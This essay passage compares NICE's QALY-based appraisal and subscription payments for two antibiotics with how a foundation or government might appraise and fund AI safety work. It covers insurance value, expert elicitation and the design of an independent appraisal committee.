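To set the fee, NICE considered five kinds of value that ordinary appraisals leave out. Its committee reached the same conclusions about them for both drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam.

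| Kind of value | What it means | The committee's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | A drug that kills few kinds of bacteria replaces one that kills many, which slows resistance | None, since both drugs act on many kinds |
| Transmission | Treated patients infect fewer people | Probably none |
| Enablement | Operations, transplants and chemotherapy can go ahead | Real, but only partly in the model |
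| Diversity | Doctors depend less on any one drug | Real, but not in the model |
| Insurance | A working drug is ready if resistance defeats the others | Real, but not fully in the model |

The effect on transmission was uncertain. A drug that shortens hospital stays reduces the spread of infection, but keeping very ill patients alive may lengthen their stays and increase it.

### From a laboratory dish to 16,200 QALYs

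EEPRU, the university research group that built the model, found three randomised trials of cefiderocol. Two included only patients with infections that standard drugs could treat, and the third included very few patients with the relevant type of resistance. EEPRU therefore used a surrogate outcome, whether the drug stops bacteria from growing in a laboratory. To link laboratory results to deaths and days in hospital, it used two published studies for urgent cases and the judgement of five to seven experts for the rest. NICE's committee called the surrogate reasonable but uncertain.

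EEPRU first estimated the QALYs gained per patient with the drug's price set to zero, and converted any savings in hospital care into QALYs at £20,000 each. It then multiplied the total per patient by the number of patients expected over 20 years. This gave the health gain to the NHS before paying for the drug, which officials could use to work out the highest price worth paying.

The committee had to choose several inputs with little evidence. Analysts estimated from laboratory records that either 600 or 1,300 patients a year would be eligible, depending on how they inferred the site of the infection. The committee chose the higher figure. Projections from European data showed resistance to cefiderocol rising by less than 0.2 percentage points in 20 years, but the committee assumed 5% on the advice of a specialist member.

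With these choices, the model gave 5,400 QALYs for cefiderocol. The committee doubled this because it thought at least twice as many patients would need the drug as EEPRU had counted, and then added 50% for value missing from the model. For ceftazidime–avibactam, it started from 3,700 QALYs, doubled them and added 20%, according to NICE's *Ceftazidime with avibactam for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections* (2022).

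Finally, the committee assigned at least 60% of the 20-year total to a ten-year contract, roughly the share of benefits that other drugs produce in their first ten years on the market. At £20,000 per QALY, 60% spread over ten years justifies a payment of £1,200 a year for each QALY in the total. The table uses that rate for every stage of the estimate.

| Stage | Cefiderocol, QALYs | Payment justified per year | Ceftazidime–avibactam, QALYs | Payment justified per year |
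|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the committee's inputs | 5,400 | £6.5 million | 3,700 | £4.4 million |
| After doubling the patients | 10,800 | £13.0 million | 7,400 | £8.9 million |
| After adding for missing value | 16,200 | £19.4 million | 8,880 | £10.7 million |

Before the appraisal began, the NHS had capped each contract at £10 million a year. Both drugs were worth less than the cap on the model's estimates alone, and more than the cap after the committee's adjustments. Ceftazidime–avibactam would have stayed below it without the last 20%. Clinicians partly supported doubling the number of patients by naming groups that EEPRU had left out, but the committee published no calculation for the 50% or the 20%.

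Officials set the cap without using QALYs. They took published estimates of what all countries together would have to pay to make a new antibiotic worth developing, and scaled them to England's share of the drug market. In practice, the QALY estimates served mainly as a check that £10 million was not too much. Rough estimates are better suited to that more modest task than to setting a price.

### What is readiness worth?

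Insurance value is the part of the scheme most like AI safety work. EEPRU explored it by modelling a 1% chance that a bacterium treatable only with the new drug would emerge. The outbreak would begin after ten years with 25 infections a year and grow by 20% annually. About 650 people would be infected by the end of year 20, which the 1% chance reduces to 6.5 expected infections. Even if the drug gained each person 10 QALYs, the expected benefit would be 65 QALYs, about 1% of the model's total for cefiderocol.

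The committee thought this overlooked why people buy insurance. People pay more than the expected loss to insure their houses because they are risk averse, and the committee agreed that the NHS should probably do the same to protect against untreatable infections. But the committee had no basis for deciding how much extra to pay.

At the workshops reported by NICE, NHS England and DHSC, a committee member pointed out that a drug's estimated value in the modelling rose with the number of patients treated. A drug that hospitals held in reserve would therefore look less valuable, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

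A funder could add a similar allowance for risk aversion to an AI safety grant, but it would change the decision only when the two options were close. In the two-option model, if the grant is known to remove one millionth of the risk, safety work averages about 24,000 QALYs and the application yields 100,000. A 50% allowance would raise the safety estimate to 36,000. The funder would have to more than quadruple the original estimate before it exceeded the application's.

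The evidence for the two kinds of insurance also differs greatly. Drug resistance already contributes to an estimated 35,200 deaths a year in the UK, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025). The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) is based on national surveillance, and EEPRU could use records from 98% of England's hospital laboratories. Forecasts of resistance may still be poor, but analysts have a trend to start from, and the drug can be tested on resistant bacteria before anyone needs it. Analysts of AI safety have no past AI catastrophes to count and cannot test a safety method against one.

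Antimicrobial resistance also tends to leave time to react. The outbreak in EEPRU's scenario grows for years, and the NHS can let a subscription lapse after three years if the drug works less well than hoped. An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to try again. That makes paying in advance more important, but it also means a funder may never find out whether it paid for the right thing.

English taxpayers pay for the antibiotics and English patients get a large part of the benefit, although the incentive to develop new drugs depends on other countries paying too. England has less than 1% of the world's population, so a government that counted only its own citizens would pay far too little to prevent a global catastrophe. It could instead copy the cap and pay a fair share of what the world needs to spend. If the world needed to spend $10 billion a year, a country with 3% of the world economy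 would owe $300 million a year. The government would no longer need to estimate how much risk its own grant removes, but somebody would have to show that $10 billion was the right total.

AI companies also differ from antibiotic makers because they create the danger that safety work is meant to reduce. A public subscription for their safety research could pay for precautions the companies should fund themselves.

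### Points instead of QALYs

NICE and NHS England decided not to repeat the exercise for every antibiotic because it had taken too many people too long, and academics advised that reliable methods would take years to develop. Under the new scheme, an expert panel gives each drug points for its effectiveness and the need for it, its pharmacological advantages and its benefits to the health system. The points place the drug in one of four payment bands, worth £5 million to £20 million a year in England. The budget is £100 million a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. Companies must meet conditions on supply, careful use and monitoring.

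NHS England (2024) invited bids in August 2024 for contracts due to start on 1 April 2026. The contracts will now start in 2027, according to *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026), which cites a government progress report. NHS England's *Evaluation of antibiotic products for antimicrobial subscription model scheme* (2026), a contract notice first published in June, covers further help from NICE with the evaluations.

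Other countries may adopt subscriptions too. The EU adopted a reform of its pharmaceutical laws on 25 November 2026. *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*, from the German Center for Infection Research, includes a call for Germany to use the voluntary subscription model.

Points are a sensible way to rank antibiotics, but they can't show whether an antibiotic is worth more than a cancer drug, or whether a safety grant is worth more than an AI tutor.

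### What effective altruists could borrow

When NICE gave up the model, it kept the panel, the criteria and the published rules. Tom Drake of the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, argues that effective altruists lack this procedural side of HTA. His CGD paper *Beyond Cost-Effectiveness* (2023) compares HTA with effective altruism, concentrating on GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Drake finds that the two traditions have much in common, including a broadly utilitarian outlook and a reliance on cost-effectiveness, but differ in four ways.

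One question is whether evidence from one place applies in another. Drake thinks effective altruists tend to treat a programme's cost-effectiveness as fixed, whereas HTA agencies expect it to change with local disease, staff and prices. GiveWell objected in a forum discussion of Drake's post. It had recently extended funding for a malaria programme in Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Togo, but paid only for an orderly exit from Chad, where the programme fell below GiveWell's standard. Drake welcomed the correction but still thought such analysis was the exception among effective altruists as a whole. For AI applications, the trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee support Drake's general point. For safety work, the equivalent question is whether a method that works on one company's model will work on the next.

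HTA agencies consider more than cost-effectiveness, including who benefits, whether illness ruins families financially and whether a technology is truly new. Ben Stewart, a commenter, worried that copying them would make effective altruists neglect unusual but valuable causes. Another commenter, Jason, argued that a donor who can't change what others fund should give extra weight to whatever those funders undervalue. Drake replied that donors should first decide what is most valuable and then look for funding gaps. That order works for a public list of priorities, but a funder deciding on one grant needs to assess its value and the funding gap together.

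Effective altruists freely criticise each other's estimates, but Drake notes that they have no formal stage at which an independent group discusses the evidence and reaches a view. HTA also gives a role to patients, manufacturers, universities and governments, while philanthropic priorities mostly reflect the values of donors, who are usually not the people they hope to help.

Participation can reveal what an analysis has missed. In the antibiotic appraisal, consultation respondents pointed out that some patients can't take the older drugs because of the risk of kidney damage, and so would have no good alternative. EEPRU, which had missed this, ran a new analysis, and the committee assumed that 20% of patients were in this position. A foundation that published its model of an AI tutor might hear from teachers about similar omissions. It is harder to find anyone to speak for the beneficiaries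 of safety work, because they include everybody.

Drake recommends that effective altruist organisations try HTA-like procedures and commission an independent group to study how philanthropists set priorities. Jason responded with value-of-information reasoning about the procedure itself, arguing that closer study of local conditions costs money and is worth it only if a lot is at stake and the results could change a decision.

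### Getting numbers from experts

Committees often need numbers they can't get from data. Structured expert elicitation is a way to get them from specialists while limiting common errors, such as overconfidence and deference to whoever speaks first.

The organisers start by training the experts to express uncertainty as a probability distribution. In one common exercise, each expert gets 20 counters, each representing a 5% probability, and spreads them along a scale of possible answers. To check calibration, the organisers can ask questions whose answers they already know. If the ranges an expert is 90% sure of contain the truth only half the time, the expert is overconfident, and the organisers may give that person's answers less weight.

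Each expert then answers the real questions alone and writes down their reasons before hearing from the others. The organisers either average the experts' distributions or lead a discussion until the group agrees on one.

The method used to combine estimates at this last step can decide whether a grant is made. The safety programme in an earlier section was worth funding if more than 7% of an improvement on benchmarks carried over to dangerous behaviour. If three experts estimate 1%, 5% and 30%, the funder should pay if it uses the average (12%) but refuse if it uses the median (5%). The average is right if each expert is equally likely to be correct. In that case, the grant is justified only because of the expert who estimated 30%, whose reasons deserve a close look.

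Calibration is the weakest step when experts estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, because no comparable question has a known answer to test them against. Organisers could test the experts on what next year's models will do, but the forecasting studies found that people who agree about the near future can still disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

The antibiotic appraisal used formal elicitation of expert judgment to link laboratory results to patients' outcomes, but all four main inputs for the untreatable outbreak came from one specialist on the committee. A funder of AI work should take the most care over estimates about a catastrophe, because they have the least data behind them and matter most.

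### A committee for AI funding

An appraisal committee would need a question narrow enough to answer, such as whether a foundation should spend its next $100 million on a particular outbreak-detection system or a particular safety programme, given what others will fund anyway. Whether AI safety is more important than AI in medicine is too broad a question.

People who gain nothing from the answer should write the assessment. EEPRU did this for the antibiotics. Some companies wanted to submit their own models in future, but academics warned that outsiders would struggle to find bias in such complicated models, and smaller companies might not be able to afford the work. Independence would be harder to achieve in AI safety, where many specialists work for AI companies or depend on a few donors. These specialists could give evidence and answer questions without drafting the assessment or voting.

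The committee should publish its reasons, including the model's estimate, each adjustment to it, and whether the decision would be the same without that adjustment. NICE published enough detail to show that adjustments based on judgement tripled the estimate for cefiderocol. A reader who accepts the doubling but not the further 50% increase can easily recalculate the result.

The committee should also set a date to review its decision. NICE will review its cefiderocol guidance if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations, but it has set no date. The subscription contract, by contrast, ends after three years unless the NHS extends it. For AI, a year might be long enough, after which payments would stop unless the committee renewed them. The committee could also require a study alongside the grant, as in approval with research.

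### The case against

Such a committee could be too slow. In January 2019 the government promised to test antibiotic subscriptions, and the first two contracts took effect three and a half years later. Under the simpler points system, the process that began with the 2024 tender will last until 2027. Even a six-month appraisal would cancel the benefit of a grant that only made an application launch six months sooner. A committee might therefore review only large grants, or approve a first instalment before it finishes its review.

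Companies and specialists with an interest in the result would try to influence it. At the antibiotic workshops, industry representatives argued for a higher cap and a larger role in the modelling. Companies that have spent years developing a product to meet published criteria will also resist any change to them. Rules on conflicts of interest help, but a committee without AI specialists would have trouble noticing when somebody misled it.

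A formal procedure can also make a guess look like a finding. The committee called its estimate of 16,200 QALYs highly uncertain, but officials needed a single number for the negotiations. The uncertainty about AI catastrophe is so much greater that a committee might do better to publish only a range and the switching value, and let the funder judge whether the true value is probably above or below it.

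Most importantly, few bodies could act on the answer. NICE can advise the NHS to buy a clinical AI tool, but it can't tell the government to spend the money on AI safety instead. A finance ministry controls both budgets, though it rarely compares individual projects across them. A foundation whose remit covers both causes could set up a committee now. The OpenAI Foundation is one, but its ties to an AI company would give people good reason to doubt any committee whose members it chose.
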